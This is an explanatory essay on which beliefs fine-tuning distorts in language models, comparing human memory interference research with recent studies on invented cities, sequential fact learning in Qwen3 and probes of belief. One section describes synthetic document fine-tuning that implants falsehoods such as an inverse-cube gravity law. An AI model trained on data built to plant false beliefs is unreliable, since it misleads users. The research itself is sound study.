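# What human memory research predicts about which beliefs fine-tuning distorts

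## What it means for fine-tuning to corrupt a belief

Fine-tuning trains an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model a task, a style of answering or new facts. It can also unintentionally make the model get things wrong that it used to get right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, illustrate this with a model that places Milan in Italy. Its trainers then teach it about invented cities, including "Bergadena" (a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena), which they place in Greece. Afterwards the model places Milan in Greece too, although none of the new examples mentions Milan.

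Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people for about a century. Learning one thing can interfere with the memory of another, and misleading information can change what someone remembers of an event. Their findings are fairly specific about which memories suffer, and could suggest predictions for fine-tuned models, where the question is still largely open. Few model experiments were designed to test those predictions, so much of the comparison is inferred from experiments that researchers ran for other reasons.

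### One set of weights for all the facts

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities using its weights, a very long list of numbers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how pretraining sets the weights. The model receives the opening of a passage, for example from a Wikipedia article, and predicts what follows. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. After training on a large part of the internet, the model writes fluently and has learned many facts.

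Fine-tuning continues to adjust the model's weights, using other material such as questions paired with good answers. Post-training covers all training after pretraining, including fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

A single nudge is a weight update. In its simplest form it looks like this:

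$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, and $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the training example. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so the update moves the weights the opposite way, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The loss covers only the training example, so nothing in the formula rewards preserving the model's belief that Milan is in Italy unless the trainers add a term for that.

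That can do harm because the network doesn't keep Milan and Bergadena in separate places, unlike a database, which would keep them in separate rows. Kaplan and colleagues base their explanation on the premise that new facts enter the same store as old ones. An update that raises the score of "Greece" after "Bergadena" also raises it, by a smaller amount, after any name that the network represents in a similar way. One of these side effects rarely changes an answer, but thousands in the same direction can.

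### How to tell what a model believes

Saying that a model believes Milan is in Italy means that it asserts this, relies on it and gives it high probability across many different questions. It doesn't imply that the model has experiences. Belief corruption occurs when training replaces a correct belief with a wrong one or makes the model less certain of it.

The most obvious way to test a belief is to ask the model about it. Researchers can get a finer measure from the probabilities behind the answer. If "Italy" falls from 99% to 60%, it is still the model's most likely answer, but the belief has weakened. Researchers can also train a probe, a small separate classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes a sentence) to predict whether the model treats the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from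 a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. Finally, researchers can give the model a task in which the fact matters without asking about it directly, such as planning a train journey from Milan to Athens.

These measures can disagree badly. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each one followed from its premises. The model always answered YES, so its accuracy was 50%. But in random pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had the larger gap between YES and NO scores about 89% of the time, and a probe ranked the pairs correctly 96% of the time. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as YES raised accuracy to 81% without changing the weights. Anyone who fine-tunes a model and then counts wrong answers could mistake this kind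 of bias towards YES for lost knowledge.

The gap can be large for ordinary facts too. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which a scoring method ranks the correct one higher. Across three open models, a probe scored on average 40% higher in relative terms than the best method that used only the models' output probabilities, with a range of 14% to 57% across models. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

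Probe results alone don't establish what a model believes, so other tests still matter. A probe learns whatever separates the true sentences from the false ones in its training data, which may not be truth. Herrmann and Levinstein report that some early probes scored above 80% on plain statements but fell to between 40% and 60% once the test set included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists among its limitations that a truth probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Even a good probe shows only that information is present, not whether the model uses it.

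A model's behaviour can also be inconsistent. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses free answers, practical tasks and probes to assess how deeply a model holds an implanted falsehood. The researchers trained one model to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but then correctly identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

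Herrmann and Levinstein treat belief as a matter of degree. An internal state counts as more belief-like the better it meets four standards: accuracy on settled questions, coherence across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniformity across subject areas, and actual use in producing the output. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn a similar idea into a test that needs no access to the model's internals. They asked a model about each case in 16 different ways, requesting a probability, a yes-or-no decision or a bet, and checked whether a single inferred degree of belief per case could predict answers they had held back. It ranked those answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones.

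Their cases concerned uncertain matters, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, rather than stored facts like the location of Milan. The result is still a reason for care, because a single question is a poor guide to what a small model believes, and many fine-tuning experiments use small models. Kaplan and colleagues' models, for example, have between 1.5 and 8 billion weights.

### Three kinds of damage

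A target belief is one that the new training data directly contradict. Slocum and colleagues wrote tens of thousands of documents in which bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, and trained a model on them. The model came to give 450°F as its answer. The damage to the target belief is intentional, because this method, synthetic document fine-tuning, aims to replace it.

The belief about Milan is a bystander belief because the new data never mention Milan and nothing about Bergadena gives a reason to change it. A model can lose bystander beliefs suddenly. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on facts about new individuals. Its recall of the individuals from pretraining collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones.

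A logically related belief lies between these, because the new data bear on it without mentioning it. After training on the false law of gravity, the model of Slocum and colleagues also gave different estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. In one sense, this change was not an error. If a country moved its capital, a model that learned of the move should also change its answer about where the embassies are. A shift in a related belief is damage only because the premise is false. So counting changed answers doesn't show whether a model is reasoning well from a false premise or its memory is deteriorating.

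### Hidden or gone

When a model stops giving a correct answer, the fact may have been erased from its weights, or it may still be stored there but the model has lost access to it. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, which covers both erasure and loss of access.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used models' answers to distinguish facts a model has not encoded from facts it has encoded but cannot recall. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when shown the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears. They count it as known only if the model also answers four separate questions about it, two of which ask about the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts in the test but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without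 reasoning first. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not directly recall, which the researchers compare to a word on the tip of the tongue. These failures occurred without any new fine-tuning, so a study of fine-tuning has to measure access before as well as after.

Fine-tuning can produce the same condition. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on invented biographies of two groups of people, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details overlapped with those of only one group. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly returned as fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined without recovering. The old biographies never reappeared in training, so the model must still have stored the details it recalled again after the collapse.

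*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split with an artificial grammar. A model fine-tuned on text that left out some of the grammar's rules soon stopped using those rules in its output. It could still interpret them in its input, and that ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training. Both results suggest that whether knowledge is hidden or gone depends on how far the training run has progressed.

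The evidence for lost access is weaker when the model can't recall a fact at all. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model twenty invented facts one after another and found 54 cases in which it failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, a sentence stating that fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from the original training. They rightly call this indirect evidence of lost access, because the higher probability doesn't prove that the answer could be retrieved.

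### Four terms from the study of memory

Retroactive interference occurs when learning something new impairs a person's memory of what they learned earlier. For example, someone who has used a new phone number for a year may no longer remember the old one. A model that starts placing Milan in Greece after fine-tuning shows the same outward pattern.

In proactive interference, earlier learning harms memory for what is learned later. For example, people still write last year's date in January because the old habit interferes with the new fact, even though they know what year it is.

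The fan of a subject is the number of facts in memory about it. If a person knows only that a neighbour plays the cello but knows fifty things about a brother, the fan is one for the neighbour and fifty for the brother. The idea is that facts about the same subject compete when someone tries to retrieve one of them.

Suggestibility is the tendency to take misleading information into one's memory or beliefs. For example, two friends go on holiday together, and one later mentions rain on the last day, which was actually dry. A month later, both remember rain.

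### Which beliefs suffer most

The question is which of a model's correct beliefs a given training set will corrupt most. A useful answer has to rank those beliefs before training.

In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) studied a closely related question for passages of text. They fine-tuned models on 85 tasks, one at a time, and measured how much worse each model became at predicting some 140,000 passages of the kind it had seen in pretraining. More than half of the variation could be explained by multiplying one number for each passage, representing how fragile it was, by one number for each task, representing how destructive it was. This suggests that a large part of a passage's risk doesn't depend on what the model learns next, and that some of the rest depends on the particular pairing of passage and task.

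Similarity to the training data is a natural candidate for predicting which beliefs fine-tuning harms, but it needs testing like the other candidates. Jin and Ren measured similarity in wording, internal representation and gradients, and no measure had a correlation with forgetting above 0.1. Their units were long documents containing many facts, so similarity may still predict harm to single beliefs, and the results with invented cities strongly suggest that it does.

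| Candidate predictor | Correct beliefs it marks as most at risk |
|---|---|
| Similarity | Those whose subject the network represents much as it represents the subjects in the new data |
| Number of facts per subject | Those about subjects with a large fan, if human memory is the guide |
| Strength of the prior belief | Those the model held with least confidence before training |
| Plausibility of the falsehood | Those whose false replacement fits well with everything else the model has learned |
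| Repetition | Those the training set contradicts most often |
| Surprise | Possibly any belief, if the new text is improbable enough to force large updates |

Each of the seven cases that follow tests one or more of these predictors, which sometimes conflict. A model has many facts about Napoleon and probably holds most of them firmly, so the large fan suggests those beliefs are vulnerable, but their strength suggests they are safe. An absurd claim should have trouble replacing the belief it targets, but because the model assigns it a very low probability, training on it also produces a large update, which may distort bystander beliefs.

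## Learning facts one after another: people, early networks and current models

The simplest way to study interference is to teach people one set of facts, then another, and then test them on the first. Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker did this in 1900 with pairs of nonsense syllables. People who studied a second list remembered fewer of the original pairs than people who studied only the first list. MacLeod, in *Interference theory*, credits them with first defining what psychologists now call retroactive interference.

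Later experimenters increased the conflict by giving both lists the same cues. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) gives the example of someone who learns locomotive–dishtowel, table–street and carpet–idea, and then learns locomotive–banana, table–basket and carpet–pencil. On each trial the person sees a cue, tries to supply the answer from the current list, and then sees the correct one. At various points during the second list, the experimenter asks for the old answers. Psychologists call this the A–B, A–C design, where A is the cue and B and C are its old and new answers. It resembles fine-tuning that contradicts a target belief, because the question stays the same and the answer changes.

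### What people lose

In 1959 Barnes and Underwood used this design to track how people forgot old answers while learning new ones. The cues were nonsense syllables and the answers were adjectives, as in dax–regal. People practised the new adjectives for up to twenty trials, and their recall of the old ones fell gradually, according to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). McClelland and colleagues report that people could still recall more than half of the old answers after they had stopped improving on the new list.

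Barnes and Underwood let people give both answers to each cue. If a test allows only one answer, a person who sees "dax" and gives the newer adjective may still know "regal". When the test allows both, a person who leaves out "regal" is more likely to have forgotten it.

That distinction mattered because psychologists had two explanations of interference. John McGeoch proposed one of them, response competition, in 1932. Many psychologists had assumed until then that memories fade with time, but McGeoch objected that time by itself explains nothing. Two students in an experiment by Jenkins and Dallenbach (1924) had forgotten far less after sleeping than after a similar time awake, which suggested that what happens in the interval matters more than its length. The case is clearer for language models, because their weights don't change between training runs. If a model loses a fact, some later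 training must have caused the loss.

In response competition, learning "banana" does nothing to the stored link between "locomotive" and "dishtowel". The two answers compete when the person tries to remember. A simple version makes the chance of recalling the old answer depend on its share of the total strength:

$$P(\text{dishtowel}) = \frac{s_{\text{dishtowel}}}{s_{\text{dishtowel}} + s_{\text{banana}}}$$

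Suppose "dishtowel" has a strength of 4. Before the second list, the only competing word, "banana", has a strength of 0, so the person always recalls "dishtowel". Once practice has raised "banana" to 4, the chance of recalling "dishtowel" is 50%, although its strength has not changed.

Melton and Irwin added unlearning in 1940 because they thought competition alone couldn't account for all the data. In their theory, learning "banana" also weakens the link to "dishtowel". Barnes and Underwood's result looked like strong support, because people still forgot when asked for both answers, which should have removed the competition. *A Model for Interference and Forgetting* (Mensink and Raaijmakers, 1988) reports that this result convinced most memory researchers.

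The agreement ended in the 1960s, when several experiments found proactive interference on the same kind of test, meaning that people who had learned an earlier list recalled less of the later one. Unlearning can't explain this, because no further list followed that could have weakened the later one. Either competition affected the test after all, or some other process was involved.

Mensink and Raaijmakers then built a model that reproduced the main findings without any unlearning. In their model, each memory includes some features of the context in which it formed, and a person's context drifts over time. The more the current context overlaps with the stored one, the easier the memory is to retrieve. Shortly after the second list, the context still resembles the one in which "banana" was the right answer, so "dishtowel" is harder to retrieve even though it is intact. The fall in recall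 that Barnes and Underwood measured is therefore well established, but its explanation remains open. The same difficulty arose later in experiments on misled eyewitnesses.

A language model makes the two explanations easier to separate, at least on paper. The model gives every possible next token a score $z$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_B = \frac{e^{z_B}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The old answer B can become less probable because its own score falls, as in unlearning, or because the score of C rises, as in competition. Standard training on C does both, raising the score of C in proportion to $1 - p_C$ and lowering the score of B in proportion to $p_B$. If the old answer is "dishtowel", the downward push on its score is strong when its probability is 0.9 and almost gone when its probability has dropped to 0.01. In principle, training can therefore stop the model from giving an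 old answer well before it has undone everything that supported that answer. Shared weights complicate this because each training step also changes scores that the training example doesn't involve.

### Small networks that lost nearly everything

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen tested sequential learning in a connectionist network, a small forerunner of today's language models with a few layers of units joined by adjustable weights. They began with arithmetic, training the network on the 17 sums that involve adding one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it got them all right. Then they trained it only on sums that involve adding two. According to French, its accuracy on the first set fell to 20% within five trials and to 1% within another five. After fifteen trials it couldn't answer any of them.

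They then ran a version of the Barnes and Underwood experiment. The network received two inputs, one for the cue and one to indicate which list to answer from, so in principle it had enough information to keep "dishtowel" and "banana" apart. People lose old answers while they are acquiring new ones, but the network lost virtually the whole A–B list before it had produced a single correct answer from the A–C list. This loss is hard to describe as competition between two learned responses, because the network could not yet give any of the new ones.

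McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. In 1990 Roger Ratcliff also found it in networks of different types and sizes. French traces the problem to the single set of shared weights, which also lets a network apply what it has learned to new cases. A network that has learned the ones has weights that work for the ones. Training on the twos changes those weights to values that work for the twos, and even a small change can ruin the earlier solution.

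### Bringing old material back

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, repeated the arithmetic experiment and saw the same collapse. Their network answered an average of 8.6 of the 16 ones problems correctly after one pass through the twos, and 2.8 after five. But they did not blame the networks, and pointed out that children don't learn arithmetic this way. A child who has moved on to 2 + 3 still sees 1 + 3 on worksheets.

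So they phased in new problems while phasing out the old problems. After its last practice on the ones problems, the network trained for 35 more passes on other problems, and at the end it still answered 91% of the ones problems correctly. They had changed only the schedule, not the network or the learning rule.

Hetherington and Seidenberg also tested whether the network had lost the ones entirely. After strictly sequential training on the ones and then the twos, it got 12.5% of the ones right. Three passes of retraining raised this to 86.3%, but the network did about as well on a completely new set, the threes, over the first five passes. The ones showed a clear advantage only over 25 passes. That advantage shows that some trace of them remained, but the quick recovery alone is poor evidence for it.

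Another objection was that these networks started out knowing nothing, whereas an adult who learns dax–regal already has decades of experience with language. McRae and Hetherington (1993) trained networks on random samples from a domain before the sequential test. According to French, this eliminated catastrophic interference, provided that the domain had a lot of internal structure. *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French's summary of a workshop where Hetherington presented the technique, attributes the effect to how the network represents new items. Prior knowledge spreads out their representations, so they overlap less and training on one item disturbs the others less.

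There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, at the workshop Hetherington measured forgetting by how long the network took to relearn the old items, which is an easier test than recalling them without any relearning. Second, the condition about structure matters a great deal for facts. A network that has learned the regularities of English spelling can fit a new word into them, but it can't use any regularity to work out that "dax" goes with "regal", or when a particular person was born.

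Language models have had far more training before fine-tuning than any network of the 1990s had before learning new facts, and this does seem to help. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that large pretrained networks resist forgetting significantly better than networks trained from scratch, and that the resistance grows with scale. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* goes further, arguing that large pretrained models have fundamentally changed the problem of interference. That may well be right for learning a new task, but arbitrary facts are a harder case, for the reason just given.

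### A fast store and a slow one

McClelland and colleagues accepted that networks like McCloskey and Cohen's forget catastrophically, and asked how the brain avoids it. They proposed the theory of complementary learning systems, in which two parts of the brain learn at different speeds. The hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain, stores new experiences quickly. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus later reinstates recent memories in the neocortex repeatedly, mixed with other material, and the neocortex changes a little each time.

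People with hippocampal damage can lose memories from the months or years before the injury while keeping much older ones, as if the older memories had already moved elsewhere in the brain. Animal experiments show the same pattern more clearly. When researchers damaged the hippocampus of rats within a day of an experience, the rats later performed no better than chance on a test of it. Rats did much better when the damage came later, even though more time had passed since the experience, so simple fading of the memory can't explain the difference.

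McClelland and colleagues illustrated the benefit of mixing new facts with old ones, using a small network that knew some facts about plants and animals, including that robins and canaries can fly. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, the network learned quickly but began to treat other animals, and to some extent even plants, as able to swim and unable to fly. This made its knowledge of robins worse and its knowledge of fish slightly better. When they mixed the penguin in with the original facts, the network learned about it much more slowly, with almost no interference.

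The robin in this simulation is a bystander belief, like Milan in the experiment with invented cities. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of new facts corresponds to teaching the network only about the penguin. A language model has something like a fast store, since it can use a fact in its prompt without any change to its weights. But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't replay older knowledge alongside the new unless developers add it to the training data.

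French describes a technique that Anthony Robins introduced in 1995 to reduce forgetting without the original training data. Before teaching a network anything new, Robins fed it random inputs and recorded its outputs. These pairs roughly capture what the network has learned. Mixing them into the new training significantly reduced forgetting, though not as much as the real old examples would have.

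Brains, like networks, sometimes seem to forget catastrophically. French also reports on rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had learned the 8-second one, so they seemed to have kept nothing from their earlier training. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch quickly between them, so here too the outcome depended on the training schedule.

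### Twenty facts in Qwen3

O'Neill and colleagues studied sequential learning in Qwen3, a current family of open language models from Alibaba. Their main experiments used a version with four billion weights. They wrote twenty invented facts into the model one at a time, without resetting the weights between facts, and then tested it on the first nineteen.

One of their invented facts is that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The test questions never appeared in training, and many required the model to apply a fact as well as repeat it, for instance by working out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the exact conclusion asked for.

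The researchers compared two ways of presenting a fact. The model trained either repeatedly on the same statement in two fixed formats, or on 24 varied examples, which included rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact in some situation, and contrasts with what people normally believe. By the end of the sequence, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. For a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8% respectively.

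An obvious explanation is that varied examples make a fact more robust. To test this, O'Neill and colleagues wrote each of 24 facts into the model in both ways, then followed each with the same ten facts, again in both ways. The table shows how often the model still answered questions about the original fact correctly.

| How the original fact was presented | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
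|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether a fact survived depended almost entirely on the training that came after it, and little on how robustly it was first learned. Presenting the later facts through varied examples raised accuracy on the original fact by an average of 37.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Presenting the original fact through varied examples changed its survival by −2.4 points (−9.2 to 4.1), an interval that includes zero.

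The experiment doesn't quite show that variety itself protects older facts, because O'Neill and colleagues didn't match the two conditions for the size of the update. They point out that 24 steps on one repeated sentence move the weights further than 24 steps spread over varied examples, and larger moves tend to cause more forgetting. Varied examples may protect older facts mainly because their steps move the weights in different directions and partly cancel out.

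Varied prompts alone were not enough. The researchers also tried distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has the new fact in its prompt. With the same varied prompts, accuracy on earlier facts was 13% when the model trained on answers the copy had written in advance, and 27% to 31% when it trained on answers it generated itself. They also tried forcing each fact's update into different directions from the previous ones, to keep the updates from interfering. Accuracy on the harder questions was 46.7% with this constraint and 44.4% without it. The updates had overlapped very little to begin with, so this is a weak test of the older idea that overlap causes forgetting. That idea also concerned overlap in how a network represents its inputs, not in its updates.

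In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact, yet usually kept much of the log-probability it had gained. All of these cases came from training on repeated statements, and 68.8% of the wrong answers in them contained material from a fact the model was trained on later. This looks like response competition, except that the intruding answers belonged to different questions. A person in the Barnes and Underwood experiment has two legitimate answers to "dax", whereas the model was asked about one invented fact and replied with another, as though the latest training had become its answer to anything unfamiliar.

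Some of the decline was general. After the model was taught twenty facts through varied examples, its average score on a set of unrelated tasks, including school mathematics, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. When the researchers put the invented facts back in the prompt, it still answered 77.4% of the harder questions correctly. So most of the failures on earlier facts weren't just failures to reason, though a weaker model will do worse on every kind of question.

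The 46% and the "more than half" that people kept in 1959 measure different things, so it isn't reassuring that they are close. Barnes and Underwood gave every old cue a new answer, which should be about as disruptive as later learning gets, whereas Qwen3 was later taught different facts. The 46% is also a share of all the questions about earlier facts, including any that the model couldn't answer even right after it was trained on the fact.

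### What later training should do to earlier beliefs

These experiments predict that fine-tuning will harm some earlier knowledge in any model, and that the amount of harm will vary widely with choices developers control. Mixing old material into the training should reduce the harm, as it did for the arithmetic problems and the penguin, and so should presenting new facts in varied forms. The evidence for mixing comes from small networks, animals and theory about people, while the evidence about presentation comes mainly from Qwen3, which was trained on one new fact at a time, with no old facts mixed in.

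The human findings don't predict such a large effect of presentation. French reports that when people learn a list, adding new items lowers their recall of earlier ones, but strengthening some items, for example by repeating them, doesn't lower their recall of the rest. If models behaved the same way, adding more new facts would harm older ones, but drilling each new fact with the same sentence would do no extra harm. In Qwen3, this drilling severely harmed the older facts. However, the human result is best established for recognition tests, and Barnes and Underwood found that extra practice does harm memory for old answers when the old and new answers share a cue.

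Research on varied practice has mostly studied its effect on the practised material itself. People who practise something in varied ways often learn it more slowly, but remember it for longer and apply it more flexibly. Qwen3 showed a similar gain in flexibility. After learning a single fact from repeated statements, it could often state the fact but not answer the question, and its accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher when graders gave credit for stating the fact. With varied examples, the difference was only 3 to 4 points. Unlike in people, varied examples did not measurably help a fact survive later training, but they did protect facts learned earlier. The classic experiment by Barnes and Underwood does not show whether people get this benefit too, because it varied the amount of practice on the second list, not the type.

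## Invented cities: how similarity decides which facts are lost

In the experiments described so far, the later material either reused the old cues, as when "dax" got a second adjective, or had no obvious connection to the old material, as when Qwen3 learned one invented fact after another. Most fine-tuning data fall between these two cases. Bergadena and Milan are different places, but a network may well represent them similarly. Psychologists have argued since the 1920s about how such similarity affects memory.

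### A paradox about similarity

In 1931 John McGeoch and W. T. McDonald had people learn a list of words and then a second list, whose words resembled the first list's in meaning to varying degrees. People recalled less of the first list when the meanings were closer, and they recalled least when the second list contained close synonyms. Textbooks turned this into a law that interference increases with similarity.

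The law can't hold all the way to identical lists, because studying the same list again is just more practice, which improves memory. According to the Skaggs–Robinson hypothesis, which Edward Robinson put forward in 1927, people recall most when the two lists are identical, least at some moderate similarity, and somewhat more again as the lists become unrelated. Charles Osgood, who set out the paradox in 1949, thought this attempt to solve it was too vague. The hypothesis doesn't specify where the low point lies, so almost any result fits some part of the curve.

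Osgood's solution was to treat the similarity of the cues separately from the similarity of the responses. He could do this because Hamilton and Gibson had earlier run experiments with the same materials, drawings paired with nonsense syllables. Hamilton changed the drawings on the second list but kept the syllables, and people remembered the original pairs better the more the new drawings resembled the old ones. Gibson changed both the drawings and the syllables, and found that resemblance between the drawings made memory worse. When the drawings looked nothing alike, neither experiment found much effect. Osgood added an experiment in which only the response changed. People who had learned to answer "elated" to a pair of letters forgot less if the new answer was "high" than if it was "left" or "low".

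He combined these results into a surface whose height shows the help or harm for each combination of cue similarity and response similarity. The surface also fits McGeoch's results with synonyms. McGeoch's lists changed cues and responses together, and the words never became quite identical, so the lists covered only the part of the surface where harm keeps growing as similarity increases.

Each of these claims about human memory also yields a prediction about language models if we treat an invented place as the new cue and its country as the new response.

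| Human claim | Prediction for what a model knows about real cities |
|---|---|
| McGeoch and McDonald | The more the invented names resemble real ones, the more facts the model loses |
| Skaggs–Robinson | The loss is greatest at moderate resemblance and smaller for names that are nearly identical |
| Osgood | Similar names in a different country do harm, similar names in the same country help, and names with no resemblance do neither |

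Later psychologists proposed corrections to Osgood's surface, and researchers are still studying whether similarity helps or harms memory in people. *Semantic relatedness proactively benefits learning, memory, and interdependence across episodes* examines how earlier learning affects later memories and gives reasons to expect either result. Related memories may compete, or the new material may remind people of the earlier memory, so that they link the two and remember the new one for longer. An ordinary weight update has no step in which the model recalls Milan while it learns about Bergadena, so fine-tuning probably doesn't produce this second effect.

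### Sorting what a model knows

To measure what fine-tuning destroys, Kaplan and colleagues first had to establish what their models knew. They used a method that Zorik Gekhman and colleagues introduced in 2024. They asked the model each question 20 times, each time after three randomly chosen example questions with answers. A fact is "highly known" if the model's top answer is right every time, "maybe known" if it is right only some of the time, "weakly known" if it is never right but the right answer still turns up when the model samples less likely answers, and "unknown" if the right answer never turns up.

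The questions came from Wikipedia data and asked for a place's country, a capital, a work's language, or a work's country of origin. For the smallest model, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, 46.6% of a set of 3,530 questions were highly known and 15.8% were unknown. The researchers fine-tuned it on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on held-out highly known facts of the same four types.

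During the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, levelling off once it had learned them. When the researchers trained the same model on the known facts alone, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%. For two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, final held-out accuracy was 11 to 12 points lower when the training data included the unknown facts.

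So the damage came from learning new facts, not from fine-tuning on questions and answers. New facts could cause it in at least three ways. Training a model to answer questions it can't answer may teach it to guess, even on questions it used to answer correctly. The new facts may compete with the old ones for limited storage. Or new facts may disturb only those old facts whose subjects the network represents similarly to the new subjects.

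### A million invented places

Kaplan and colleagues separated these explanations by inventing places. They cut real place names into tokens, recombined the pieces into names like Bergadena, and discarded any result that matched a real place. For comparison, they generated random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned every invented place a real country at random, and the question was always which country the place is in.

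With a million invented names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million, although the model learned all of them perfectly. If the model were learning to guess, names and identifiers should have done the same harm, because it starts out equally ignorant of both. If storage were running out, the harm should have grown with the number of new facts in both conditions.

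A further experiment varied how closely the invented names resembled those of real cities. The researchers replaced one or two tokens of each blended name with tokens from identifiers, which gave four kinds of name. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's representations of each kind of name and of real cities, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. They also trained a probe to tell real cities from things that aren't places. Then they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

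| Invented names | Mean cosine with real cities | Probe's probability of "city" | Loss on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Blends with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Blends with one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Blended names | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is the best evidence so far that similarity predicts harm, and it fits McGeoch's graded claim well. Unlike most explanations of forgetting, this one relies on a measure, the cosines, that was available before training began. The order of the four cosines was also the same at every layer of the network except the earliest.

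This result has two possible explanations. Tokens from identifiers make an invented name less like a real city's name, but they also mark it as odd, and the network could learn to treat anything with such a marker as a separate topic. Either effect could protect the facts about Milan, and the two are hard to separate because a name with a distinctive marker also has a more distinctive representation.

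The other limit matters more for predicting which beliefs suffer. The experiment compares training sets, and it shows that training on city-like names harms a model's knowledge of real cities more than training on identifiers does. It does not show that the real cities closest to the new names suffer most within a single training set. That is a natural inference, though, and Kaplan and colleagues' explanation of their results implies it.

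### A store made of products

They model the network's factual knowledge as an associative memory. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, the list of numbers with which the network represents it, and each answer $y$ has a direction $u_y$ that raises the score of that answer. Multiplying an answer by a key gives a grid of numbers, and the store $W$ is the sum of these grids over all the facts:

$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, k_x^{\top} \qquad\qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

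Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, and $s_y(x)$ is the score that answer $y$ gets when someone asks about $x$. To look up Milan, the network applies the store to Milan's key. Every stored fact contributes its answer in proportion to how much its key resembles Milan's. Milan's own entry contributes "Italy" at full strength, Turin's adds to the score for "Italy", and Athens' adds a little to the score for "Greece". The network answers correctly as long as "Italy" has the highest score.

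Fine-tuning adds to the same store. One training step on a new subject $x_j$ with answer $a_j$ adds another product of an answer and a key:

$$\Delta W_j = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)\, k_{x_j}^{\top}$$

The learning rate is $\eta$, and $\bar u_j$ is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction, so the step shrinks as the model learns the fact. Applying this change to the key of an old subject $x_h$ gives its effect on the old fact:

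$$\text{change in } s_y(x_h) \;=\; \eta \times \big[\,u_y^{\top}(u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)\,\big] \times \big[\,k_{x_j}^{\top} k_{x_h}\,\big]$$

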